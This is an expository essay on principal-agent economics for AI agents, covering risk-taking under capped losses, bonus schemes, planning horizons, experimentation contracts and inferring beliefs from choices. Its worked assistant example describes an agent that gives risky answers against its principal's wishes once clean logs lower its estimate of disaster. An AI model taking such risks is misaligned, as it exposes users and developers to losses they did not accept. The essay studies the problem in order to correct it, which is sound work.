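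The last two columns show one agent as it learns. Suppose its belief about the disaster rate is a Beta(1, 19) distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain probability. The mean is 1/20, or 5%. Each disaster the agent sees adds one to the first number, and each extreme answer that passes without disaster adds one to the second. If the agent reads the logs of 20 extreme answers to other users, none of which led to disaster, its belief becomes Beta(1, 39), with a mean of 2.5%. Its budget hasn't changed. With a budget of 20 units, it prefers the extreme answer both before and after reading the logs. With 50, it goes from being indifferent to preferring the extreme answer. With 100, it switches from the moderate answer to the extreme one, as does a principal who has read the same logs.

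Clean logs can also create a disagreement between agent and principal, and more clean logs can then end it. With 80 units and no logs, both prefer the moderate answer. After 11 clean logs, the estimate is 1/31, or 3.2%, and the agent switches to the extreme answer. The principal switches only after the 17th, when the estimate reaches 1/37. Between those points, the agent acts against the principal's wishes because of evidence that both have and interpret the same way.

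Evidence of danger may not be enough to stop a poor agent from choosing the extreme answer. If the first log shows a disaster, the mean estimate of the probability of disaster rises to 2/21, or 9.5%. The principal can then expect to lose about half a unit on average from the extreme answer and gain 7 from the moderate one. An agent with 20 units still prefers the extreme answer, because 9.5% is below the 10% at which it would switch.

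Most of this is an odds effect, since the evidence concerns the gamble that the agent accepts or declines. The derived attitude to risk also changes slightly. Suppose the assistant can first tell a joke that either adds 10 units to the user's patience or removes 10, and that the joke is unrelated to the quality of its answers. With a budget of 50 units and an estimate of 5%, it should tell the joke if the chance of success is above 48.7%. After the 20 clean logs, the threshold is exactly 50%. The slight taste for risk came from a bend in the value function at 50 units, where the best answer changed from extreme to moderate. After the clean logs, the best answer no longer changes there.

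### Changing the rewards

In the published case, a principal who can set the agent's rewards gains nothing by raising the penalty for disasters. If the penalty is 1,000 units instead of 100, an agent with 10 units still loses only 10, and its averages stay at 9 and 8. The larger penalty affects only an agent with more than 100 units, and that agent already agreed with the principal.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues conclude that the principal has to reward safe outcomes instead. They prove in Proposition 1 that the principal can rule out a given bad outcome if two actions have no possible outcomes in common. In the proof, the principal adds a bonus to every outcome of the action that cannot lead to the bad outcome, and raises it until the agent always picks that action. In the assistant example, the vague answer always leaves the user neutral and the extreme answer never does, so a large enough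 bonus for leaving the user neutral prevents the disaster.

A bonus above 9 is enough to make the agent choose the vague answer whatever it believes, since the extreme answer can never be worth more than 10 and the vague one is already worth 1. The principal doesn't need to know anything about the posterior, but the bonus can leave the principal worse off. Vague answers are worth 1 to the principal, while the extreme answers were worth 4.5 at a disaster rate of 5%. At that rate, the principal is better off with this bonus only if the actual loss from a disaster is more than 170 units.

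The paper also claims that, without the vague answer, no change in rewards could guarantee that a poor agent avoids the disaster. This seems too pessimistic. The moderate and extreme answers share an outcome, a satisfied user, but only the extreme answer can lead to disaster. Suppose the principal adds a bonus of s to every outcome except the disaster. The agent then receives s for certain after a moderate answer, but only 95% of the time after an extreme one. An agent with 10 units prefers the moderate answer once s exceeds 40. The disjoint outcomes in Proposition 1 are therefore sufficient but not necessary, because it is enough that one action cannot produce the bad outcome.

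For a single round, the principal can do better still by setting the bonus at 100 − b, which is 90 for an agent with 10 units. The agent then gains 100 from a satisfied user and loses 10 in a disaster. The difference of 110 is the same as the principal's difference between +10 and −100. All the other differences match too, so the agent makes the principal's choice at every value of d. The bonus works like a deposit that the agent forfeits after a disaster. The principal has to know the agent's budget and the full size of the loss to set the bonus, but not what the agent believes. In a longer conversation the principal would have to recalculate it, because the prospect of later bonuses gives the agent more reason to keep the user.

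The principal could also build in the caution of the previous section by having the agent judge the extreme answer by the worst 20% of its posterior. Under Beta(1, 19), the average disaster rate in that fifth is 12.7%, so an agent with 20 units chooses the moderate answer, as the principal wants. But this caution weakens as clean logs arrive. The agent switches to the extreme answer after six of them, although the principal wants the moderate one until the 17th. To choose the right level of caution, the principal would have to know how spread out the posterior is and how quickly it will narrow.

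### Whether real losses stop at the budget

These remedies matter only if the agent cannot lose more than its budget. In the assistant example, a designer could make it lose more, because training allows a penalty larger than the reward earned so far. The user becomes very dissatisfied in the same round in which the conversation ends, so the designer could record the full −100 before closing the episode, and an ordinary penalty would then work.

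The assumption is more plausible when the reward scale has a floor or the harm appears later. If users rate answers from one to five stars, a useless answer and a disastrous one may both get one star. Damage discovered a month later may never reach the agent's record. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which an agent manages a company's money and has no further part in its affairs after a bankruptcy.

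Employees are in a similar position. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies engineers who propose changes to a product and know more than the company about how good the changes are. The company launches a change if a noisy experiment shows a large enough improvement. It pays the engineer a fixed bonus for each launch plus a share of the change's long-run value. If the change turns out to be harmful, the company can charge the engineer only up to a cap.

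Suppose a change gains 10 with probability 0.8 and loses 100 with probability 0.2, for an average of −12. An engineer with a 10% share and no cap on losses expects to lose 1.2, so doesn't propose it. If the company can charge the engineer at most 2, the engineer expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The share of long-run value was supposed to discourage such proposals, but with the cap it encourages them.

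Liu and colleagues looked for the contract that, whatever the engineer knows, guarantees the company the largest fraction of what it could earn if it knew the same things. In their basic model, a change has either a default value that both sides know or an alternative value that only the engineer knows. When the default is favourable and the cap is tight, no contract of this form guarantees the company anything. With an intermediate cap, every contract that guarantees the company something includes a launch bonus, even though the bonus also pays engineers for lucky launches. With a loose cap, the best contract gives the engineer a share of the long-run value. If the engineer's private knowledge can take almost any form, no such contract guarantees the company anything across all projects, although one can for sufficiently profitable projects. A principal with no information about the agent's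 beliefs may therefore be unable to correct for capped losses through pay alone.

A language model may also not respond to its budget at all. Rong and colleagues found that models differ in how much their own resources affect their risk-taking, and that Gemini's cautious behaviour hardly changed when its resources did. The thresholds above describe an agent that maximises its clipped reward. A principal who relied on them for a model with a fixed habit of caution would wrongly expect trouble at low budgets.

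### Planning further ahead

The principal may also care about a longer period than the agent plans for. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that an agent may have a short horizon because its designer chose one or because computing power is limited. They suggest lengthening the horizon, since the survival theorems imply that an agent with more to lose takes fewer risks.

In the assistant example, the remedy needs only a few rounds of planning to work at moderate budgets. Suppose the agent is certain that the disaster rate is 5%. If it plans for one round, it prefers the moderate answer only when its budget is above 50 units. This threshold falls to 40 units with two rounds, 30 with three and 20 with four. At these budgets, a failed moderate answer leaves the agent with some units, but a disaster ends the conversation, and the agent loses more from that with each round added to the plan.

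At 20 units or less, a failed moderate answer ends the conversation, just as a failed extreme answer does, and moderate answers fail twice as often. A longer horizon therefore can't move the agent from the extreme answer to the moderate one. A long enough horizon moves it to the vague answer, which never fails. In the paper's solved example, the agent stops taking the risky action once the horizon reaches a length between 100 and 200 rounds. Starting from 10 units, it then needs 11 vague answers to get above 20, each worth 6 units less to the principal than a moderate one.

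The extra length the horizon needs depends on the agent's beliefs. As a rough rule, Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that the number of extra rounds needed is proportional to the value of the agent's position divided by the safer action's survival advantage. At 10 units, the vague answer's survival advantage over the extreme one is d. If clean logs make the agent more optimistic, lowering d from 5% to 2.5%, the ratio rises from 9/0.05 = 180 to 9.5/0.025 = 380. A horizon that was long enough before may then be less than half the length needed.

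The principal's own preference can also change with the horizon. In a single round, the principal prefers the moderate answer by 2.5 units. But the principal gains nothing more from a user who leaves, and with 20 units or less the extreme answer keeps the user 95% of the time, compared with 90% for the moderate one. Once the rest of the conversation is worth more than 50 units to the principal, the extra 5% chance of continuing outweighs the 2.5 units, and even a principal who bears every loss in full prefers the extreme answer.

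Telling an agent to plan further ahead also works only if the agent can do so. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested language models as financial managers in a simulated company that could go out of business. Human experts kept the company in business in every run and scored $152.2 million. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 80% of its runs and scored $78.8 million, while every other model survived fewer than half. The study found that the models did not plan consistently over long horizons. Size alone did not explain the results, since Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.9 times as much as a version with 397 billion parameters. The study dates from March 2026, so later models may do better.

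### Paying for experiments

Economists have studied a related problem in which the agent's work produces the evidence. A company funds a scientist, or an investor funds an entrepreneur, and neither side knows at first whether the project can succeed. Each failure is evidence against the project, but only if the agent actually tried.

Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, studied an entrepreneur who can secretly spend the investor's money on herself. Suppose the project is good with probability ½, and a funded attempt at a good project succeeds 20% of the time. After one failure, the investor's probability that the project is good drops to 0.4/0.9, or 44%. If the entrepreneur diverted the money, she made no attempt and learned nothing, so her own probability is still 50%. The investor now makes decisions based on a belief that the entrepreneur knows is too pessimistic,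 which Bergemann and Hege describe as a hidden action leading to hidden information about beliefs.

Bergemann and Hege found that funding stops too early whether or not the investor can see how the entrepreneur uses the money. An investor who can see this has the same beliefs about the project as the entrepreneur, but can't credibly threaten to stop, because if the entrepreneur diverts the money, the project is still as promising as before and worth funding. An investor who can't see it will stop by a definite date, since every apparent failure lowers the investor's estimate of the project's chances. In the 2001 version, they concluded, to their surprise, that both sides are better off when the investor can't see. The abstract of the published version, *The Financing of Innovation* (2005), more cautiously describes a trade-off between the two arrangements. It still reports that an investor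 who can see slows the release of money over time, while one who can't speeds it up.

The same example shows how large the bonuses must be to keep an agent working while both sides learn. Suppose each attempt takes 1 unit of effort and the principal will pay for two attempts, with a bonus for success. If the agent works on the first attempt and fails, the chance of success on the second is 0.444 × 0.2 = 0.089, so the second bonus must be at least 1/0.089 = 11.25. An agent who shirks the first time still has a 10% chance on the second attempt, which then has an expected profit of 0.1 × 11.25 − 1 = 0.125. The first attempt must offer at least that much expected profit, so the first bonus must also be 11.25. If the agent could not shirk and stay optimistic, a first bonus of 10 would be enough. If the agent values later payments less than earlier ones, the first bonus can be smaller than the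 second.

*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) added private information about the agent's ability. Ability matters because a failure is stronger evidence against the project when the agent is skilled. Suppose a skilled agent succeeds at a good project half the time and a less skilled one 20% of the time, and the project is again equally likely to be good or bad. On the first attempt, their chances of success are 25% and 10%. After three failures, the skilled agent's chance on the next attempt has fallen to 5.6%, while the less skilled agent's is 6.8%. If an attempt costs 6% of the prize, the skilled agent should stop after three failures and the less skilled one after four.

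If the principal knew the agent's ability, it could charge an upfront fee equal to the agent's expected profit, and the project would run for the right length of time. When only the agent knows, a skilled agent can take the contract meant for a less skilled one and keep the extra profit. Halac and colleagues showed that the principal limits this by offering two contracts. Under these, the skilled agent stops at the right time, but the less skilled one typically stops too early. In their main model, the agent can owe the principal money, so neither result depends on limited liability. They also found that improving the agents' ability can lower the average success rate, because the principal may respond by cutting the less skilled agents' projects even shorter.

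An agent may also receive good news that the principal doesn't see. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, gives the example of a scientist who notices a promising result under the microscope. In the earlier example, an agent who knows that the project is good needs a bonus of only 5, since the expected payment of 0.2 × 5 = 1 covers the effort. A principal who heard about the finding would like to cut the bonus from 11.25 to 5. The agent would therefore keep quiet, because the larger bonus gives an expected gain of 0.2 × 11.25 − 1 = 1.25 from each attempt, while the smaller one gives an expected gain of zero.

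Li proved that the principal can do no better than to ignore reports when setting pay. In Li's model, a project can sometimes succeed even if its quality is low, and an optimal contract sets in advance a schedule of bonuses for success. The bonuses are high and rising during a research stage, when even an agent without a finding works. They then drop to a constant low level, at which only an agent who has had good news keeps working. Proof of the finding wouldn't help the principal, because the problem is that the agent conceals good news rather than inventing it. The result depends on the finding being conclusive, but a schedule set in advance is still close to optimal if the finding is nearly conclusive.

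### Choosing what the agent learns

A principal can also influence the agent's choices by choosing what to disclose when it knows something the agent doesn't. Suppose the assistant has 10 units and one round left. A quarter of users are touchy, and giving them an extreme answer leads to disaster 20% of the time. The rest never react badly to one. An assistant that can't tell them apart estimates d at 5% and gives everyone the extreme answer, which is worth an average of 4.5 to the principal. If the principal reveals which users are touchy, the assistant gives them the moderate answer, because 20% is above its threshold of 10%, and still gives the rest the extreme one. The principal's average rises to ¼ × 7 + ¾ × 10 = 9.25, although the rewards and the agent's budget are unchanged.

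Disclosure works here because it moves the agent's belief out of the range where the agent and the principal disagree. If the touchy users had a disaster rate of 8%, no honest information about the user could raise the agent's estimate above 8%, and it would keep giving everyone the extreme answer.

In that example, news changes only the odds. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026) studies a case where news also changes how cautiously someone judges them. A sender decides in advance how informative a report to give a receiver. The receiver judges losses by conditional value at risk, the measure from the previous section that averages over the worst cases. She later sees the true state of the world and adjusts her level of caution so that her judgements before and after are consistent.

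Suppose a bad state and a good state are equally likely. The loss is equally likely to be 10 or 6 in the bad state, and 4 or 0 in the good one. The receiver measures risk by averaging over the worst half of cases. Before she knows the state, those are the losses of 10 and 6, so she puts her risk at 8. If the bad state then occurs, consistency requires her to keep valuing it at 8, the plain average of its two losses. If the good state occurs, under Liu's rule she considers only the worst case, which is 4. Her later assessments therefore average 6.

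Suppose the sender gives her an almost conclusive report before she makes her first assessment. In the bad state, she averages over the worst half of that state alone and gets 10. In the good state, she still gets 4. Her assessments now average about 7, although the possible losses are the same. A sender who wants her to be more worried should therefore tell her early, and one who wants her to be less worried should say nothing, because in this example no report, however vague, would bring the average below 6.

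More generally, Liu notes that a sender can't gain unless there is some information it would want to share. Even then it may not gain, because the receiver's possible beliefs after the report must average to her prior, so a report that could reassure her could also alarm her. Liu cites evidence that information changes people's attitudes to risk, but the rule for how they change is a consistency requirement, not an observed pattern. It is hard to believe that many people become risk-neutral when they learn they are in the bad state and as cautious as possible when they learn they are in the good one.

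### What the principal has to know

To predict a single answer, the principal needs the agent's estimate of d, its budget, and whether it will have to account for losses beyond that budget. For a longer conversation, the principal also needs the agent's horizon. To predict what the agent will do after its next piece of evidence, even all of this isn't enough. Three assistants might each put the disaster rate at 5% and still respond very differently to one more log:

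| Belief about the disaster rate | Estimate now | After one clean log | After one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 10% chance that it is 50%, otherwise zero | 5% | 2.6% | 50% |

With 100 units and one round left, all three assistants choose the moderate answer today. After one clean log, only the third switches to the extreme answer. With 20 units, all three choose the extreme answer today, and after a disaster only the third becomes more careful. A principal who knows only the averages can't tell the assistants apart until they have seen the log.

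The principal also has to decide its own attitude to risk, which the example assumes is neutral. If it values a disaster at −200 instead of −100, its threshold falls from 2.7% to 1.4%, and agent and principal disagree over a wider range of beliefs. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a set of three papers from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examines whose attitude to risk an AI agent should follow. It argues that an agent acting as its user's proxy calls for a different approach from one that resembles an off-the-shelf tool. It also points out that a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal and moral liability, so the user may not bear the excess loss alone.

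Finally, the principal needs to know what evidence the assistant will soon receive. An assistant with 80 units and a Beta(1, 19) belief will give a moderate answer this evening. If it receives a dozen clean logs overnight, it will give an extreme answer to the same question in the morning, against the wishes of a principal who has read them all.

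## Inferring beliefs and risk attitudes from choices

To predict the assistant's next answer, the principal had to know what the assistant believed and how it valued the possible results. Someone who only watches an agent choose has to infer both at once, and the same choices often fit several combinations of beliefs and values.

### Two explanations for the same bets

Suppose a hotel owner bets on whether next summer will be sunny or wet. She thinks the two are equally likely, but an extra dollar is worth three times as much to her in a wet summer, when the hotel earns little. If g(x) is the utility of winning x in a sunny summer, she values a bet at

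½ × g(sunny payoff) + ½ × 3 × g(wet payoff)

A second owner thinks a wet summer has a probability of ¾, and a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather. She values the bet at

¼ × g(sunny payoff) + ¾ × g(wet payoff)

The first value is always twice the second, so the two owners accept and refuse the same bets. An observer can't tell whether a hotel owner who bets on rain expects it or needs the money more when it rains.

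Karni (2007) gives the general argument in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs*. We can multiply the probability of each state by a positive number γ, which may differ between states, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If we also divide the utility in each state by that state's γ, the products of probability and utility keep their proportions, so every choice stays the same. In the example, γ is 3 for a wet summer and 1 for a sunny one.

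Watching the owners react to news doesn't help distinguish them. Suppose a dry spring is four times as likely before a sunny summer as before a wet one. After a dry spring, the first owner gives sun a probability of 0.8, so her weights on the two payoffs are 0.8 and 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The second owner's weights are simply the probabilities, 4/7 and 3/7. Both pairs are in the ratio 4 to 3, so the owners still agree about every bet.

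Economists usually get around this by assuming that a given prize has the same utility in every state, a convention that goes back to Leonard Savage. Karni points out that Savage's axioms don't imply the convention and that no choice within his framework could test it.

Dividing a utility function by a constant doesn't change its Arrow–Pratt coefficient, so both owners are equally averse to a coin toss with known odds, whatever the weather. The observer has difficulty only with bets on the weather itself, where a refusal may reflect a belief, a need for money or a dislike of risk.

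Whitmeyer's *Calibrating the Subjective* (2025) shows how little we can infer from such a refusal. It starts from a result by Matthew Rabin (2000). If someone always turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich she is, then under expected utility she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. That is absurd, and many economists have taken it as a reason to doubt expected utility. But Rabin's argument assumes that she believes the stated odds.

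Whitmeyer lets the agent have her own probability for the winning state and allows her utility to depend on the state. Her refusal of one bet then guarantees that she will refuse another on the same event only if the second has at least as large a loss and no better a ratio of gain to loss. Someone who refuses to risk $100 for $110 must refuse to risk $1,000 for $1,100, but she may well risk $1,000 for $1,200. For example, a risk-neutral person who thinks she has a 47% chance of winning refuses the first bet solely because of the odds, since she expects to lose $1.30 on it, but she accepts the last because she expects to gain $34.

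### A misleading utility curve

An observer who knows the odds can still make mistakes. After one successful trial, the agent with the project and the coin values budgets of 0, 1, 2 and 3 units at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Suppose an observer who doesn't know about the project offers the agent coins with various odds and finds that its threshold is ⅓ with 1 unit and ⅔ with 2. The observer would recover the same four numbers and mistake them for the agent's utility of wealth, a curve that bends upward and then downward.

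Economists have a well-known explanation for such curves. In 1948, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed that the curve of utility against income bends downward at low incomes, upward in the middle and downward again at high ones. They wanted to explain why the same people buy insurance and lottery tickets.

The agent with the project would also buy both lottery tickets and insurance if it could trade in fractions of a unit, even though its basic utility is a straight line. With 1 unit, it would pay 0.1 for a ticket that brings it to 2 units if it wins, as long as the chance of winning is above 4.8%. At that chance, the ticket returns only about half its price on average. With 2.2 units and a 10% risk of losing 1 unit, it would pay up to 0.2 for full insurance, which is twice the average loss.

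The observer's curve correctly predicts the agent's answers to these bets until the project closes, its price changes or the agent learns something. If the entry price rose from 2 units to 3 and the project kept its surplus, the bends would move up by one unit. We would not expect them to move with the project's price if they reflected a taste for particular levels of wealth.

### Offering the same bet again

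Changing what the agent knows is a more direct test. The observer keeps the budget fixed, gives the agent new information, and offers the same bet again at the same known odds. If the agent has a fixed utility of wealth, its choice cannot change.

With several identical agents, the observer can compare two groups. All the agents have 1 unit, and only the second group sees a free trial of the project succeed. Both groups are then offered a coin that wins 40% of the time. Given the thresholds already worked out, the first group refuses and the second accepts. With 2 units and a coin that wins 60% of the time, the first group accepts and the second refuses, so no single curve over wealth fits both groups.

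The two offers go to separate groups because, if one agent received both and took the first, the result would change its budget before the second. The other conditions are the same as for the original side bet, and the trial must also bring the agent no money.

The effect of the trial also depends on whether the agents expect it. An unexpected failure leaves the threshold at ½ for an agent with 1 unit, so an observer would see no change. If the agent knows a trial is coming, its threshold starts at 5/12, then falls to ⅓ after a success or rises to ½ after a failure. Announcing the trial therefore lets the observer detect a response to either result.

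If an agent's answer changes after the news, the agent does not have a fixed utility of wealth. An unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it does, because some agents that learn and plan ahead also give the same answer before and after the news. Examples are an agent with 3 units and the investor with constant relative risk aversion and freely scalable stakes.

The agent must also believe the stated odds. Whitmeyer asks why a person's decisions should be governed by the probabilities an experimenter announces. Replacing the coin with a ten-sided die and letting the agent choose the four winning faces partly guards against this problem. Whatever the agent believes about the die, the four faces it considers most likely must have a combined probability of at least 40% by its own estimate. If it still refuses the bet, the reason can't be that it thinks its chances are lower than that.

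### Attitudes that shift with experience

A change in a person's answer can still have several explanations. In *History-dependent risk attitude*, Dillenberger and Rozen (2015) propose that past disappointments and elations affect a person's attitude to risk. In their model, the decision maker evaluates a compound risk, which resolves in stages, and uses a threshold to class each result as disappointing or elating. They proved that the model is equivalent to two biases: people are more risk-averse after a disappointment than after an elation, and early results have the greatest effect.

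The first stage of a compound risk may only determine which lottery comes next, so its result can be elating before anyone has been paid. If the agent expected the free trial and has a stake in the project, a success should make it less risk-averse and a failure more risk-averse, even though its budget hasn't changed. This differs from the familiar idea that gamblers take more risks with money they have just won, under which news without gains or losses should have no effect.

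The table compares agents that have seen a success with agents that have seen a failure. It shows how each explanation alone would affect the lowest chance of winning at which they accept the side bet. In the beliefs-dependent utility used here, good news lowers risk aversion.

| Explanation | Threshold with 1 unit | Threshold with 2 units | Threshold with 3 units | Does the order of the news matter? |
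|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility of wealth | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Change only after gains or losses | Same | Same | Same | No |
| Attitude derived from the project | Lower after success | Higher after success | Same | No |
| Beliefs-dependent utility | Lower after success | Lower after success | Lower after success | No |
| Dillenberger and Rozen's model | Lower after success | Lower after success | Lower after success | Yes |

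Testing only poor agents can't distinguish three of the explanations, because they predict the same change when an agent has 1 unit. Testing agents with 2 units distinguishes the derived attitude from the others. When an agent has 3 units, the project has no effect on the side bet, so a change at that level points to beliefs-dependent utility or to history.

The order of the evidence can distinguish those two. Suppose an agent sees one success and one failure. Either order is equally likely for a good project and a bad one (0.8 × 0.2 in both cases), so the probability of a good project returns to ⅓ whichever result came first. An agent whose attitude depends on its beliefs should then treat the coin the same way in either case. In Dillenberger and Rozen's model, an agent that saw the success first should be less risk-averse than one that saw the failure first, because the earlier result has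 more influence.

Memory could produce a different kind of history dependence. Saponaro's *Risk Taking Under Assimilation and Contrast* develops and tests a model in which a risky prospect that resembles past ones attracts no attention, while a very different one attracts too much. As a result, people overlook gradual changes and overreact to sudden ones. In this model, news about the project would presumably not affect the side bet unless it changed what the agent compares the coin with. But repeating an offer could change the answer, because the second coin looks just like the first. Making one offer to each of two groups avoids this problem too.

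Biased sampling, which causes apparent risk aversion in some of the foraging models, is easier to rule out because the side bet's odds are known.

### What other choices can reveal

Karni gets around the identification problem by observing actions that change the probabilities of the states. In one of his examples, a person can diet and exercise to reduce the risk of a heart attack and can also buy insurance.

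Some invented figures show how this helps. Suppose a man's chance of a heart attack is 50% if he doesn't diet and 20% if he does. His insurance leaves him equally well off with or without an attack, at a utility of 10 if he doesn't diet and 11 if he does. Dieting itself costs him 1 unit, so he is indifferent between dieting and not dieting. He then gets a test result that is four times as likely if an attack is coming as it is if one isn't. His chance of an attack rises to 80% without the diet and 50% with it, but he stays indifferent because his insurance fully compensates him for an attack.

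In a rival account, γ is 3 for an attack and 1 otherwise, so he thinks an attack more likely but values money less if it happens. If the valuation of each action is adjusted, this account can match all his choices before the test. After the test, it multiplies the utility from each action by the ratio of the average γ before the news to the average after it, using the original probabilities. The ratio is 2/2.6 without the diet and 1.4/2 with it. Not dieting is then worth 7.7 and dieting 0.7 × 11 − 1 = 6.7, so the rival account predicts that he will give up the diet. If he remains indifferent, the observer can reject it.

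Karni proved that, with a rich enough set of actions and observations, such comparisons rule out all but one set of probabilities. He also gives an example of a principal who knows an agent's preferences and updates them correctly by Bayes' rule, but attributes the wrong prior to the agent and so fails to design a contract that gives it the right incentives. However, the method assumes that news changes only the agent's probabilities, not its utility, so it can't test whether utility depends on beliefs.

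Salonia (2025), in *Identifying Belief-dependent Preferences*, addresses that case. Suppose an investor gets pleasure of k × p from believing that the market is good with probability p. She starts at p = 0.5 and can open a report that will move her to 0.8 or 0.2, with equal probability. Her average pleasure is 0.5k whether or not she opens it, so her choice reveals nothing about k. The same is true of any report if she follows Bayes' rule, because her possible posteriors must average to her prior. (If her pleasure rose or fell in a curve, the curve would affect her choice.)

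Salonia's solution relies on people who depart from Bayes' rule because some beliefs are pleasant to hold. The person first chooses between "contingent menus", where her later options depend on the state of the world. She then sees which options she has, which gives her information about the state, and picks one. Someone who expects to distort that information may want to restrict her later options, and this preference reveals the distortion.

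In one of Salonia's examples, a donor decides how much of 10 units to give away. Only a fraction e of the gift reaches the recipient, and the donor enjoys thinking that it does some good. Her utility from giving x is log(10 − x) plus x times the fraction she expects to arrive. Suppose e is 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and she can find out which. The values in this table are averages over the two cases, using the true odds.

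| Donor's choice | Gift if e is 0.2 | Gift if e is 0.8 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay uninformed | 8 | 8 | 4.69 |
| Learn e and believe it | 5 | 8.75 | 4.92 |
| Learn e but always convince herself that it is 0.8 | 8.75 | 8.75 | 4.60 |

A donor should ask for the information if she expects to believe it. If she expects to deceive herself about it, she should avoid it, because it would lead her to give too much. But she should want it if the experimenter lets her commit in advance to a gift for each value of e. A donor who takes the information only when she can commit therefore reveals that she expects to distort it.

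Under Salonia's axioms, choices of this kind identify the person's prior, her tastes over outcomes and beliefs, her distorted posteriors and the weight she gives to them, but only if she foresees her own self-deception. The method does not work for a strict Bayesian, because it uses the distortion to infer these tastes. Risk attitudes can still be measured, since a bet on an unrelated coin shows how averse a person is to risk at each belief, even if no choice shows how much she enjoys holding that belief.

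Tastes and beliefs may also both vary for reasons the observer can't see. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, shows what an observer can learn from how often an agent makes each choice across many sets of options, together with what happens afterwards. In his model, utility does not depend on the objective state, a convention that Karni questions.

Duraj's example is an employer who hires fewer applicants from one group than from another, although both groups do the job equally well. The employer may underestimate how often members of the first group succeed, or get less satisfaction from their successes. Suppose a failure costs him 10 and he starts to hire from this group only when a success brings in 15. He may believe that 40% will succeed, since 0.4 × 15 = 0.6 × 10. Or he may know that half will succeed but value each success at only two thirds of what it brings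 in. An observer can't tell which explanation is right from his hiring decisions alone.

More varied choices can separate them. If the employer can bet on an applicant's success or failure for the same prize, and his regard for the group doesn't affect the value of the prize, he should bet on failure only if he thinks it is more likely than success. The outcomes then show whether his beliefs are accurate. For example, if he bets on success only when he puts its probability at 60% or more, and his beliefs are accurate, he should win at least 60% of those bets in the long run.

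Duraj also separates an agent whose taste changes from one that is gradually learning its fixed taste, though the two are indistinguishable in a single period. A student who becomes more willing to take the risk of a career in a start-up may have learned about the job market, changed what she wants, or discovered what she wanted all along.

### Measuring beliefs as well as choices

An experimenter can also ask people directly what they believe. Huang and Leung (2023), in *Risk attitude and belief updating*, measured risk attitudes and beliefs separately in 148 people. Each person first chose between safer and riskier options in a list, then took a 20-question reasoning test. Half the participants estimated the probability that their own score was in the top half of their session. The other half did the same for a randomly drawn number. Each person then received six signals, each correct 60%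 of the time, and gave a new estimate after each one. The payment rule gave people an incentive to report honestly whatever their attitude to risk, unlike some older rules, under which cautious people report estimates too close to 50%.

A Bayesian who starts at 50% moves to 60% after one favourable signal. In their main regression, the estimates imply these moves:

| News about | Less risk-averse participants | More risk-averse participants |
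|---|---|---|
| Own test score | 50% to 56.5% | 50% to 62.6% |
| Random number | 50% to 63.4% | 50% to 57.6% |

Huang and Leung had predicted this pattern. In their theory, risk-averse people's actions depend less on their beliefs, so accuracy matters less to them and other motives matter more. These include the wish to be certain about oneself, which encourages larger changes of belief, and the wish to avoid the effort of changing one's mind, which discourages them.

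The evidence is fragile. The main result compares people above and below the median level of risk aversion. When the researchers used the full scale instead, neither effect was statistically significant (p = 0.23 and p = 0.52). The regressions also seem to treat six estimates from the same person as independent, which would make the results look more precise than they are. The researchers didn't manipulate participants' risk attitudes, so another trait could explain the differences.

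The experiment also looks at how attitudes influence beliefs, rather than the reverse. But if the effect is real, it complicates the repeated-bet test, because cautious and bold people who see the same trial may end up with different beliefs about the project. The experimenter should therefore ask for those beliefs too instead of calculating them from Bayes' rule.

The same difficulty arises in studies of AI agents. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, in a foraging game. An agent chose one of nine locations. Location x gave x² points, but a predator was more likely to attack at higher-numbered locations, and an attack took away 10 points. The agents knew the rewards but had to learn the chance of an attack from experience, over 120 rounds alone and 60 with a partner.

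The researchers estimated beliefs and risk attitude as separate parts of one model. If V(x) is the agent's estimated chance of being safe at location x, the value of that location is

V(x) × (x²)<sup>θ</sup> − (1 − V(x)) × 10<sup>θ</sup>

A θ below 1 counts as risk aversion and a θ above 1 as risk seeking. Two other parameters describe how fast V changes after each outcome and how far that change extends to nearby locations. Without any instruction about risk, the agents had an average θ of 0.65, compared with 0.74 for people in the same game. When the agents' instructions included a short description of a risk attitude, average θ ranged from 0.33 for the "averse" agents to 1.40 for the "risky" ones.

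Okada and colleagues didn't ask the agents how likely they thought an attack was, so separating beliefs from risk attitudes depends on the assumed learning rule. Suppose an agent stays at location 2, which it knows to be safe and which pays 4 points, and won't try location 5, which pays 25. If θ = 1, the agent must think location 5 has less than a 40% chance of being safe, but if θ = 0.5, it could think the chance is as high as 63%. The estimated learning rate also shifted with θ. It averaged 0.94 for the "averse" agents and 0.45 for the "risky" ones, although their instructions differed only in the attitude described. Agents with the two most cautious descriptions never left location 1, so their choices contain almost no evidence about how they learn.

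The instructions for the "averse" agents give a stronger reason for doubt, because they described risk neutrality, in which the best choice is the one with the highest average payoff and gains and losses count equally. These agents may have been cautious despite their instructions, or they may have overestimated the danger, in which case the model recorded a mistaken belief as an aversion to risk.

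In the game with partners, cautious agents moved to riskier locations when their partners were bold. This could reflect a change in attitude or their beliefs about where their partners would go. For 53% of the agents, the best fit was a model in which θ stays fixed and the agent takes into account where it expects its partner to go. For 29%, the best fit was a model in which the partner shifts θ.

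Asking the agents to estimate the chance of an attack would help, although a language model's stated estimate may not match the one behind its choices. The repeated-bet test doesn't depend on stated estimates. It is also easier to run on a program than on a person, because an experimenter can copy an agent's entire history, add a report about one of the predators to one copy, and offer both copies the same bet on a ten-sided die.
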